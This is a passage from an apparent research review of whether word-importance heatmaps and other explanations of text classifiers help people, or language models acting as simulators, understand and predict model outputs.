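It is also unclear whether these readers misperceived the colours. Someone who gives a red full stop a 3 may have seen the red but doubted that a full stop can matter. If the scores are right, the reader ends up with a false belief in either case, but a clearer display might help only if the reader misperceived the colour.

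Other studies also suggest that people judge highlights against their own opinions. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had people mark the words that supported an answer to a question about a text, then showed these markings and machine-made heatmaps to 136 participants. The human markings overlapped little with the heatmaps, and participants found them more helpful. Pafla and colleagues propose that people check whether a heatmap highlights the words they would have picked themselves, and warn of "explanation confirmation bias".

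*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports a similar reaction from a survey of 21 clinicians, who complained that highlights based on attention had little relevance to the patient's outcome. The highlights may indeed have been poor. But a model that relies on a shortcut should also produce highlights that look irrelevant, and a reader who dismisses them for that reason will miss the shortcut.

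Prior beliefs can also distort tests of explanations. According to *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), people find it easier to predict a model that behaves as they expect, so they may do well on a test even if the explanation helped little. Readers may also attribute human intentions to the model, which a later section covers.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

If long words get higher ratings because their coloured boxes are larger, giving every word the same display area should solve the problem. Schuff and colleagues tested this in their third study by showing each word's score as the height of a bar, drawn separately from the text. They also expected people to rely less on comparisons with other words, because the bottom and top of the drawing area were fixed at 0 and 1.

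Their other remedy keeps the heatmap but changes the colours to compensate for the expected misreading. It takes the statistical model from the first study and computes, for each word,

predicted bias = predicted importance of this word − predicted importance of a reference word with the same score

To get a neutral reference word, the researchers tried 10,001 random combinations of properties and took the one with the median prediction. The program makes a word paler if its bias is positive and darker if it is negative. Changing one word also changes the ranks of the others, so the program goes through the sentence many times, making smaller changes each time. In a review that reads "many thanks 2scompany ...", it made "thanks" paler and the other words darker, and after 100 rounds almost all of the predicted bias was gone.

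That is only a prediction, however. To see what happened with real readers, the researchers showed each of the 60 participants 50 sentences in each display. These factors still had a significant effect:

| Display | Factors that affected ratings, besides the score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary heatmap | word length, how common the word is, rank |
| Bar chart | order of presentation, how common the word is, rank, position in the sentence |
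| Corrected colours | word length, sentence length, how common the word is, tone, rank, capital letters |

The bars removed the effect of word length. This supports the explanation that the effect comes from the coloured area. If people believed that longer words matter more, the effect should have appeared with bars too. But the effect of rank remained, which surprised the researchers, and the effect of position in the sentence became significant.

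The corrected colours did worse. The order of presentation no longer mattered with them, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success, but it had no significant effect on the ordinary heatmap in this study either (p = 0.26). Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way, and sentence length had a clear effect (F = 22) that it did not have on the ordinary heatmap. The correction may have done poorly because the researchers fitted it to random scores and then applied it to integrated gradients on new sentences. The corrected colours also no longer show the scores, so a reader without the average reader's biases would be worse off with them.

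The displays also changed the overall level of the ratings. After conversion from the hidden scale, ratings were about 0.4 points lower with bars than with the ordinary heatmap, and about 0.7 points higher with corrected colours. There is no correct rating, so these differences don't show which display is best.

A later paper, *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), reports another difference between heatmaps and bar charts. The experiment used a simple program that classifies a sentence by adding up dictionary scores for its words, so the displayed scores were exactly what the program used. The 200 participants each saw heatmaps, bar charts of the same scores, or no explanation. People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts, but trusted it less.

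The researchers cannot tell whether heatmaps give readers a false sense of understanding or bars keep readers from a justified one. They suggest people may read bars too low because of the "within-the-bar bias", a tendency to treat values inside a bar as more likely than values equally far above its edge. This would fit the lower ratings for bars in the 2022 study. They recommend filling the rest of each column with a second colour, which other researchers have done to reduce this bias in ordinary charts, but have not tested this on explanations.

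The choice of display also affects how people read explanations for images. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether the region marked as important in a picture matched an object in it. The answers depended on whether the region was shown as a heatmap, contour lines or a two-tone mask. People were also more willing to accept a region that was too large for the object than one that was too small.

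### How the colour of "New" affects "York"

A heatmap gives "New" and "York" separate colours, although people read them as one name. Jacovi and colleagues therefore asked whether the score of a neighbouring word changes how important a word seems. They distinguished neighbours that form a unit with the rated word from those that don't. They counted two words as a unit if they belonged to the same smallest phrase in a grammatical analysis and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. In the phrase "in New York since its IPO", "York" forms a unit with "New" but not with "since".

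A neighbouring word can affect a reader's rating of a word's importance in two ways. In assimilation, the rating moves towards the neighbour's score, so "York" seems more important than its own colour indicates when "New" is dark, and less important when "New" is pale. In a contrast effect, the rating moves away from the neighbour's score, so a dark "since" makes "York" seem less important.

With random scores, both assimilation and contrast occurred. The word to the left caused assimilation if it formed a unit with the rated word and the rated word's score was between about 0.25 and 0.75. The word to the right had no significant effect if it belonged to the same unit. Neighbours on either side caused contrast if they did not form a unit with the rated word.

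With SHAP scores, only a neighbour to the right in the same unit had a significant effect. It caused assimilation when the rated word's score was low and contrast when the rated word's score was medium. In "New York", for example, the colour of "York" affected the rating of "New", whereas with random scores the colour of "New" affected the rating of "York". Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, unlike random scores. The SHAP study was also smaller.

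They point to psychological research on two styles of processing to explain why the same neighbour can have opposite effects. People who attend to a whole tend to see its parts as more alike, while people who attend to details tend to see them as more different. A familiar phrase may encourage readers to attend to the whole, and unrelated neighbours may encourage them to attend to the details.

These effects are small compared with that of colour. In the study with random scores, the F statistic was 581 for colour, 1.5 for a left neighbour outside the unit and 0.5 for a left neighbour within it. The assimilation effect was only just significant (p = 0.04). It was no longer significant (p = 0.08) when the researchers used a different measure of how strongly two words go together, though they found similar patterns with all the measures they tried. It is fairly well established that neighbours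 can matter, but not which neighbour or in which direction. Jacovi and colleagues present their result as a proof that such influence exists in one common setting. They also question whether explanations should continue to score single words. A later section examines displays that use larger units.

### Would experts read heatmaps more accurately?

All the participants in these five studies were laypeople, mostly crowdworkers who had no stake in understanding the model. People who use heatmaps in their work might read them more carefully, or know to ignore the size of a coloured box. No one seems to have repeated the rating task with experts, and researchers who have studied experts asked different questions.

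In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles. A model suggested a category for each article and displayed its attention weights in the abstract as background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word. The experts rated how helpful the highlighted words were from 1 to 5. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.6 and bars averaged 1.8. Bars were also rated lowest for the other kinds of study. The experts reported more effort and frustration with bars than with background colour.

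These ratings measure helpfulness, not accurate reading, so they don't contradict the finding that bars remove the effect of word length. The bars were also placed differently, under the words rather than in a separate chart. But the results suggest that experts may prefer not to use the display that best prevents one kind of misreading. Extra effort is a more general problem. A review of research on image heatmaps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), reports that they can slow people down and overload them, including experts who develop AI systems.

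Technical training does not guarantee that people read explanations correctly either. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to study how they use two explanation tools, one of them the SHAP package. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. The charts were not coloured text, so this is indirect evidence about heatmaps, but it suggests that experts may make the same errors as crowdworkers.

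The rating studies have two other limits. First, Schuff and colleagues used only shades of red, so their results don't show how people read heatmaps with one colour for positive scores and another for negative ones. Second, participants rated how important a word seemed, but none of the five studies asked them what the model would do with a different sentence, so we can't assume that differences in ratings lead to differences in what people expect of the model. The 2026 experiment by Schuff and colleagues did ask for such predictions. Heatmaps made people feel more confident than bars did, but the type of display had no significant effect on how many predictions they got right.

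## Can people who have seen highlights predict what the model will do?

Experiments have not yet shown that word scores help people predict how a model will classify a text. Similar scores have helped people predict the output of models that use data in tables, and in one study, lists of words that generally influence a model helped people change its classifications. These experiments test participants harder than the rating studies did, because a prediction about the model can be wrong.

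### What makes a prediction test fair

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two ways to test simulatability. In forward simulation, a participant predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, after seeing scores for "not bad", a participant might predict the output for "not" alone.

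Either test can make an explanation look more helpful than it is. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed versions of both tests that guard against this problem.

If participants see explanations for the test items, the explanations may reveal the answers. LIME explanations, for example, can include LIME's own estimate of the model's output. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies used the same items for explanation and prediction. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied explanations of 16 examples and then made predictions about other inputs without explanations. In their counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation for the original input and made a prediction about an altered version.

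A test also needs a baseline, since people can learn something about a model just from examples of its outputs. Each participant therefore made every prediction twice. In the forward test, they first saw the 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs, and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. The result is

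effect of explanations = accuracy after seeing them − accuracy before

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but they had no group that looked at the examples again without explanations, and a second look might help by itself.

Participants can also do well by ignoring the model and giving the right answer. The text model classified 81% of film reviews correctly, so anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one could predict about 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so always giving the right answer scores only 50%. Likewise, half of the alterations in the counterfactual test changed the output. Participants also had to answer every question, because an explanation that applies to only a few inputs can look good if people can skip the rest.

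### A small gain with a wide margin

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses. Some worked with one-sentence excerpts from film reviews, which a small neural network had classified as positive or negative. Others worked with census records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME explanations listed five words or attributes with their weights instead of colouring the text.

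Hase and Bansal also tested three other methods. Anchor looks for a few words whose presence makes the prediction very likely. The prototype method shows a similar known example, and the decision boundary method shows small edits that would reverse the prediction. Before seeing any explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly for text and 70.7% for tabular data. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell after they saw explanations, with the margins of the 95% intervals.

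| Method | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (±9.58) | +11.25 (±8.83) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (±9.43) | +5.01 (±8.58) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (±9.67) | +1.68 (±10.07) |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (±13.25) | +5.27 (±10.08) |
| All four combined | +3.80 (±11.09) | +0.33 (±10.30) |

Only LIME on tabular data had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.014). This is only moderate evidence, because with ten comparisons, at least one result this strong would turn up about 13% of the time even if none of the methods worked.

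The study does not show whether LIME helped people with text. The interval runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6, so it includes gains of 5 or 10 points, which would be worth having, and losses of similar size. A large benefit is unlikely, since participants started at 62.7%, which left room for a gain of 37 points, and LIME probably gave them no more than 28% of that.

Hase and Bansal's results do not show that LIME works better on tables than on text. The two estimates differ by 10.3 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points if the estimates are independent. Researchers would need roughly ten times as much data to reduce the margin for text to 3 points. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the confidence intervals are wide.

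Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, although only the decision boundary method had a worse effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal checked whether people made better predictions when they had rated the explanation highly, and found no clear relationship. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest relationship is still possible, but researchers can't assume that an explanation helps people just because they rate it highly.

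One test item shows how word weights can mislead. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it classified as negative. The five words in the LIME explanation included all three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the constant term was 0.91. Anyone who relied on these numbers would expect the output to stay positive. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

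LIME estimates its weights by leaving words out, so the weights don't show how replacing "human" with "devoid" would affect the model's prediction. No real reviewer would write the second sentence, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their altered reviews were unnatural. They still think it is fair to ask people what the model will do with such texts, since the model makes a prediction for them too.

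Predictions were better for the item with "sucks". The model had classified the original, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment", the words with the main positive weights. With LIME or the prototype method, 5 of 6 responses correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, up from 3 of 6 before. The weights for the original were a good guide because the important words stayed the same and the main negative word was replaced with a close substitute.

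Participants also could not look back at the 16 examples during the forward test, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

### Editing reviews to change the verdict

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people more practice and added an easier task. Its models distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify only about 60% of such reviews correctly, while the models classified 88% to 90% correctly, so participants were unlikely to have strong opinions about which words should matter.

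The 173 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they first guessed whether the model had classified it as genuine or fake. They then saw the model's answer and had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or even reverse its classification. They could not change what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff.

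The model's confidence updated after each edit. During practice, most groups also saw highlights that updated with each edit, but nobody saw highlights on the test reviews. One test review followed every two practice reviews, to make remembering easier. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

One model was linear, meaning it adds up a fixed weight for each word, and the other was BERT. Some groups that worked with BERT saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients, and others saw the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT. The table gives each group's results, with falls in confidence in percentage points.

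| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Verdicts reversed, practice | Verdicts reversed, test | Fall in confidence, practice | Fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no explanation | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
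| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, the same weights and lists of cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. The evidence is firmer than Hase and Bansal's because the intervals are narrower. The estimated effect of LIME was zero, with a margin of about 5.5 points either way.

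The linear model's word weights describe exactly how it works, because it has no interactions between words. Participants still predicted only 54.5% of its outputs correctly, barely better than chance. To predict the output for a new review, they would have had to remember the weights of most of the words in the review and add them up. Arora and colleagues argue that editing is easier because it requires knowing only a few of the model's associations.

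Some highlights helped people edit while the highlights were visible. With the linear model's weights, participants reversed 36.7% of its verdicts on the practice reviews, compared with 8.2% without an explanation. On the test reviews, they reversed 16.0% if they had seen the weights and 15.0% if they had seen no explanation. The group that had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence at test by about 3 points more than the group without an explanation. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but the interval they report includes zero (−0.2 to 6.0). Integrated gradients also helped with BERT during practice but not at test. LIME didn't help in either phase.

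Participants in the LIME group paid attention to the highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words 67% of the time, a higher share than in any other group. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation.

### Why a simple imitation helped more

Arora and colleagues built the imitation by collecting 13,700 more hotel reviews, recording BERT's prediction for each, and training a linear model to reproduce those predictions. It matched BERT's predictions on 88.2% of the reviews. Both groups that used the imitation saw words highlighted according to its weights. One group also saw lists of the 20 words that pushed the imitation most strongly towards "genuine" and the 20 that pushed it most towards "fake".

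The group with the lists reversed 31.6% of BERT's verdicts on the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. This was the only clear improvement in the test phase. The group that saw the imitation's highlights but not the lists reversed 21.3%, but the interval for that gain runs from −0.8 to 15.4 points, so it may be due to chance.

This is probably because the imitation gives a word the same weight in every review, so what readers learn about it from one review applies to the others. LIME and integrated gradients score a word's role in a single review, and the same word may get a different score in the next, so a reader who has seen "family" highlighted once can't tell whether it will matter again.

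The lists' forty words are also much easier to remember than the scores in 20 reviews. The lists include words that are not in the review at hand, so they can help participants choose what to add, whereas highlights can only mark words already there. Even after the lists were gone, 18% of participants' insertions and 17% of their deletions on the test reviews involved a listed word.

The experiment does not show how much each of these reasons contributed. The imitation is a cruder account of BERT than a method that examines BERT's response to each review. It gives a different verdict from BERT on about one review in eight and ignores word order. People still learned more from this general description than from highlights computed separately for each review. But the group with the lists guessed only 55.7% of BERT's verdicts correctly, no better than the group without explanations.

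### Is the information missing, or do people fail to use it?

People may fail to predict a model because the explanation lacks the necessary information or because they can't extract it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, investigated this by training a small neural network, which they call an agent, on the information a participant would see, then testing it on new cases. If the agent does well, what the participant sees must contain the necessary information.

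The first test used the same census data as Hase and Bansal. With LIME explanations, the agent correctly predicted 94.2% of the model's outputs after 16 training examples and 100% after 100. People predicted 81.9%, which suggests that they missed much of what the explanations contained.

However, the agent had an easier task because it saw the explanation of each test case, including LIME's own prediction of the output. Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to prevent this leak. When the agent saw only LIME's weights, it scored 86.3% after 16 examples and 96.3% after 1,000. The human figure is also a composite of the baseline for all participants plus LIME's average gain across the forward and counterfactual tests. With no explanation, the agent scored 82.3% after 16 examples, about the same as people with LIME. Much of the gap may therefore be unrelated to explanations.

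Chen and colleagues' own experiments allow a fairer comparison, because people and agents answered the same kind of question with the same information. In one, participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture, with an importance score for each of the two measurements, and had to say whether increasing the length would raise the price. A model had computed the prices with a rule that differed from item to item. Each group had 20 crowdworkers, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

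| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

Both problems occurred. The SHAP scores contained little of the necessary information, as expected from the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. Neither the agent nor people did much better with them than without them. The LIME scores did contain the information, and the agent extracted nearly all of it. People did significantly better with LIME than with SHAP or no explanation, but their results varied widely. Chen and colleagues believe many participants, but not all, learned to use the scores.

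In their pilot studies, the instructions explained that a positive score means that the measurement's value contributes to a high price. This is correct, but many participants wrongly concluded that increasing the measurement would increase the price. The researchers then shortened the definition so that people would learn from the feedback instead. They also limited each item to two measurements because people in the pilots struggled with three or more, whereas a heatmap of a single paragraph can easily have a hundred scores.

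Chen and colleagues did not run these tests on text, so the tests do not establish why LIME failed to produce a clear gain on film reviews. The hotel-review results partly explain it, because people could not predict the linear model's output even though its weights were complete and correct. Better scores alone would therefore not have been enough.

### How people reason with scores

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use attribution scores. It used only tabular data, where every case had the same five attributes, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Twenty students thought aloud as they predicted which of two labels a model would give. Some saw signed scores, with red bars for attributes that favoured one label and blue bars for those that favoured the other. Others saw unsigned scores, which showed how much each attribute supported the model's prediction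 but not which label the model had predicted.

Everyone who saw signed scores came to use the same strategy. They added up the bars, often looking only at the longest ones, and chose the label with more support.

Students responded to unsigned scores in several ways. Some worked out from earlier cases which label each attribute favoured, then added up the scores. Others tried to remember cases with similar values for the highest-scoring attributes. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone, which is a mistake because an attribute's effect also depends on its value. One student, for example, decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher score than alcohol. Some students became confused and ignored the explanation.

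The researchers then tested 335 people online. In each of two sessions, participants had 10 practice cases and 36 test questions. Those who had practised with scores saw scores for only half of the test questions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for three datasets.

| Scores in practice | Scores at test | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Yes | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
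| Signed | No | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Unsigned | Yes | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Unsigned | No | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| None | No | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Participants' high accuracy when they saw signed scores during the test mainly shows that people can add up bars. The scores explained the same prediction that participants had to guess, so they nearly revealed the answer. In the forest data, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6% without the scores, slightly below that of the group that had never seen any.

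Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people kept some of what they had learned after the scores were removed. Five of the six comparisons with the group that never saw scores point that way, but only one, for unsigned scores on wine, is statistically significant. The researchers also inferred people's strategies from their answers and found that only 32% to 65% of those who had practised with signed scores still used the adding strategy without them.

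These findings may only partly apply to text. Many heatmaps use a single colour, so their readers also have to guess which way a word pushed the output. But every case in a table has the same attributes, while most words appear in only some texts. Someone who has learned how alcohol content affects a prediction about wine can apply that to the next wine, but may not see "bittersweet" again after learning how it affected the prediction for one film review. Comparing a new case with remembered ones is therefore likely to be harder with text.

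### Few human tests with recent models

The models in these experiments were small classifiers, and human prediction tests with recent language models seem to be rare. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports one with GPT-4, which is no longer current, and it tested written rationales instead of highlights. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how the model would answer a related question, first without its rationale and then with it.

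Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than the gain in accuracy justified. Participants' comments suggest that a rationale helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. This resembles the result with hotel reviews, where people benefited from information that applied to more than one text.

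No similar human test of highlights on a recent language model seems to exist. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the doctoral thesis that includes the study of highlights and false passages described earlier, evaluates highlights with automated methods, while its user study covers evidence and written explanations. Other researchers use language models in place of human readers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this for token scores. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds signs that such models rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task.

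## What do tests with language models in place of human readers show?

When a language model stands in for a human reader, learning which word mattered most does not help it predict another model's answers. Reading the most important sentence or the other model's step-by-step reasoning helps, but much of the gain comes from information about the task, which would help predict any competent model's answers. These tests are useful for comparing explanations but are weak evidence of what a person would understand.

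Researchers use language models in place of human readers because human tests are slow, expensive and imprecise. In Hase and Bansal's study, for example, every margin of error for the film reviews was above nine points. A language model can make thousands of predictions without getting tired or forgetting the examples.

### From trained students to prompted simulators

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replaced the human participant with a second model, the student, which learns to imitate the model being explained, the teacher. They compare the student to someone who studies a university's past admission decisions before applying. The committee's reasons are useful if they help the applicant predict later decisions. Accordingly,

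benefit of explanations = agreement with the teacher after training with them − agreement after training without them

As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the student sees no explanations during the test. If it did, worthless explanations could get a perfect score, for example by highlighting the first tenth of the words in every positive review and the next tenth in every negative one. Such highlights reveal the teacher's answer without showing how the teacher reached it. When Pruthi and colleagues trained students on these highlights, agreement with the teacher did not improve in most cases and sometimes fell sharply.

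The teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews. Students learned from the highlights either through training that pushed their attention weights towards the highlighted words, or by predicting both the teacher's classification and which words were highlighted. In tests of the first method, a BERT student trained on 2,000 reviews without highlights agreed with the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews. Agreement was 95.2% with highlights from attention weights, 93.6% with integrated gradients, 92.6% with LIME and 92.4% with random highlights.

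LIME's result is surprising because LIME did best of all the methods on two removal tests, one that deleted the highlighted words and one that kept only those words. Highlights can therefore identify words that matter to a model's output and still teach a student little about the model's output on other texts.

Some of the students' gains were unrelated to the teacher. An older type of network with no attention weights, trained the second way on 4,000 reviews, improved from 71.1% to 78.1% with attention highlights. Random highlights, used as a control, raised the network's score to 75.8%, producing about two-thirds of the gain.

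Pruthi and colleagues also tried a version of the test on 30 crowdworkers, who studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher model's labels for 20 without. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews. People who had seen random highlights were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of these differences was significant. With about ten people per group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about nine points, even if everyone is equally good at the task. The test was too small to confirm or refute the ranking from the student models.

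*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a student test in which attribution scores from a translation model were fed into the attention weights of a smaller student model. Scores based on attention were among the most helpful, while integrated gradients and several other gradient methods helped less. The researchers computed the scores from the finished translation and gave them to the student while it was translating, so the results only show how the methods compare with each other.

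They also trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's scores. The scores it reproduced best were the ones that helped students most. This suggests that a method can do well in a student test because its scores resemble something a transformer computes easily, which doesn't help a human reader.

Current language models can take the test without special training. A researcher puts the explanation into the prompt as text and asks the model for a prediction. In this report, a simulator is a model used in this way.

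### Naming a word and quoting a sentence

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict the answers of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages didn't answer. Each of the 1,204 test items paired a question with a randomly chosen second question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini saw the first question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to the second, once without an explanation and once with one.

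The researchers scored the sentences of each passage with an approximation of Shapley values, then scored the words of the top sentence. They inserted the results into fixed phrases. When asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf". The word-level explanation gave only "Arthur" as the most important token, while the sentence-level explanation quoted the sentence about Woolf's patent. In another version, a language model reworded the selected evidence as one fluent sentence.

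The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Selected evidence, reworded | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
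| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming more tokens made little difference. With three tokens instead of one, the largest gain for any model was 1.8 points. With three sentences, the average gain rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

In the third row of the table, adding the top token to the top sentence cut the gain almost in half for Llama, even though the explanation still included the whole sentence. The test evidently measures how a simulator reacts to a piece of text as well as how much information the text contains, so the table may not show that readers need whole sentences.

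The results also depend on which model is the simulator. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. Step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9 points, and the top token again made no difference. The two simulators made the same prediction only 29% of the time when the explanation was the top sentence.

The result for single tokens is also weak evidence about heatmaps, because the simulator received only a word, without its score, its sentence or the scores of other words. "Arthur" adds almost no information when the simulator has already seen the answer "Arthur Woolf". A heatmap's reader sees the word in context and can compare its colour with the others.

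### Information about the model or about the task?

An explanation can improve predictions of a model without revealing anything particular to that model. For the question "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?", the simulator first predicted that the target model would answer 1890. It then read the target model's reasoning, which included the point that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and changed its prediction to "not answerable", the model's actual answer. But anyone who read the passage carefully could have made the same point, and it would help predict the answer of any model that reads carefully.

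The simulator may not have had access to the passage. The paper's formula lists the passage as an input, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, a quoted sentence gave the simulator facts it could not otherwise look up, while a single word gave it almost none. That difference alone could produce the contrast between sentences and tokens.

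In the Llama test, Hong and Roth also quoted random sentences from the passage to check whether the choice of sentence mattered. These added 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top-scoring sentence, so the scores were useful for choosing sentences. But the top sentence often contains the answer to the first question, and a sentence that prompts one question may well prompt others. A stricter control would quote the sentence that best supports the right answer, chosen without looking at the model. If that helped just as much, the gain would come from the passage's content rather than from showing what influenced Llama.

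For step-by-step reasoning, the researchers did separate the two kinds of information. They gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Whose reasoning the simulator read | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | +24.0 | +16.3 | +20.1 |
| Mistral's | +19.0 | +18.4 | +21.8 |
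| Qwen's | +22.8 | +17.4 | +22.3 |

Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it also reflects how predictable each model is. Within a column, where the predicted model stays the same, that model's own reasoning helped most, but only by 0.4 to 1.2 points more than the best reasoning from another model. The best reasoning from another model therefore provided at least 95% of the gain. Hong and Roth agree that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

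They did not run this swap for highlights, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained a student model with 3 billion parameters to imitate each target model, with or without its explanations, and then tested it on new questions without explanations. The student could read the passages, so it did not need quoted sentences to learn the facts in them. Training on the top sentences changed its accuracy by −1.0 points for Llama, 0 for Mistral and +0.2 for Qwen. Training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

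The result suggests that the quoted sentences helped GPT-5-mini with the question at hand but taught little about the model's general behaviour. However, the student may have been bad at learning from quoted sentences.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator can also do well without using the explanations. Poché and colleagues study this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) with classifiers that sort texts by sentiment, emotion, news topic or the occupation of the person described. In the fullest version of the test, a simulator reads 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier gets half of the texts wrong, so a simulator that always gives the correct label should score only about 50%.

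Some simulators scored over 70% on several datasets when given only the task and the names of the classes, without any of the classifier's predictions or any explanations. A simulator that predicts all of the classifier's correct answers must also predict 40% of its mistakes to score 70%. This is possible because the same texts can be hard for both models to classify. If one model assigns a biography to the wrong medical profession, another may well do the same.

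On long film reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the correct label over 90% of the time, even without examples or explanations, but matched the classifier's output only about half the time. The simulators were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output. Explicitly telling a simulator to reproduce that output, even where the simulator disagreed with it, generally made its predictions worse.

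Explanations changed the simulators' predictions little, with 77% to 90% staying the same across prompts with and without them. Word scores, represented by LIME, significantly helped only one of the four simulators, Qwen-3.5-9B, and significantly hurt another, Llama-3.1-8B. Poché and colleagues also compared ten attribution methods with Qwen as the simulator and found no significant difference between any two. Descriptions of concepts inside the classifier did somewhat better, typically adding one to three points for three of the simulators.

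The explanations may have contained little useful information, or the simulators may have failed to use it. Poché and colleagues favour the second account because the pattern was similar for word scores, concepts and written rationales, though they do not claim to have proved it. The clearest gains came on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the idea that simulators rely less on their own judgment when the task is difficult.

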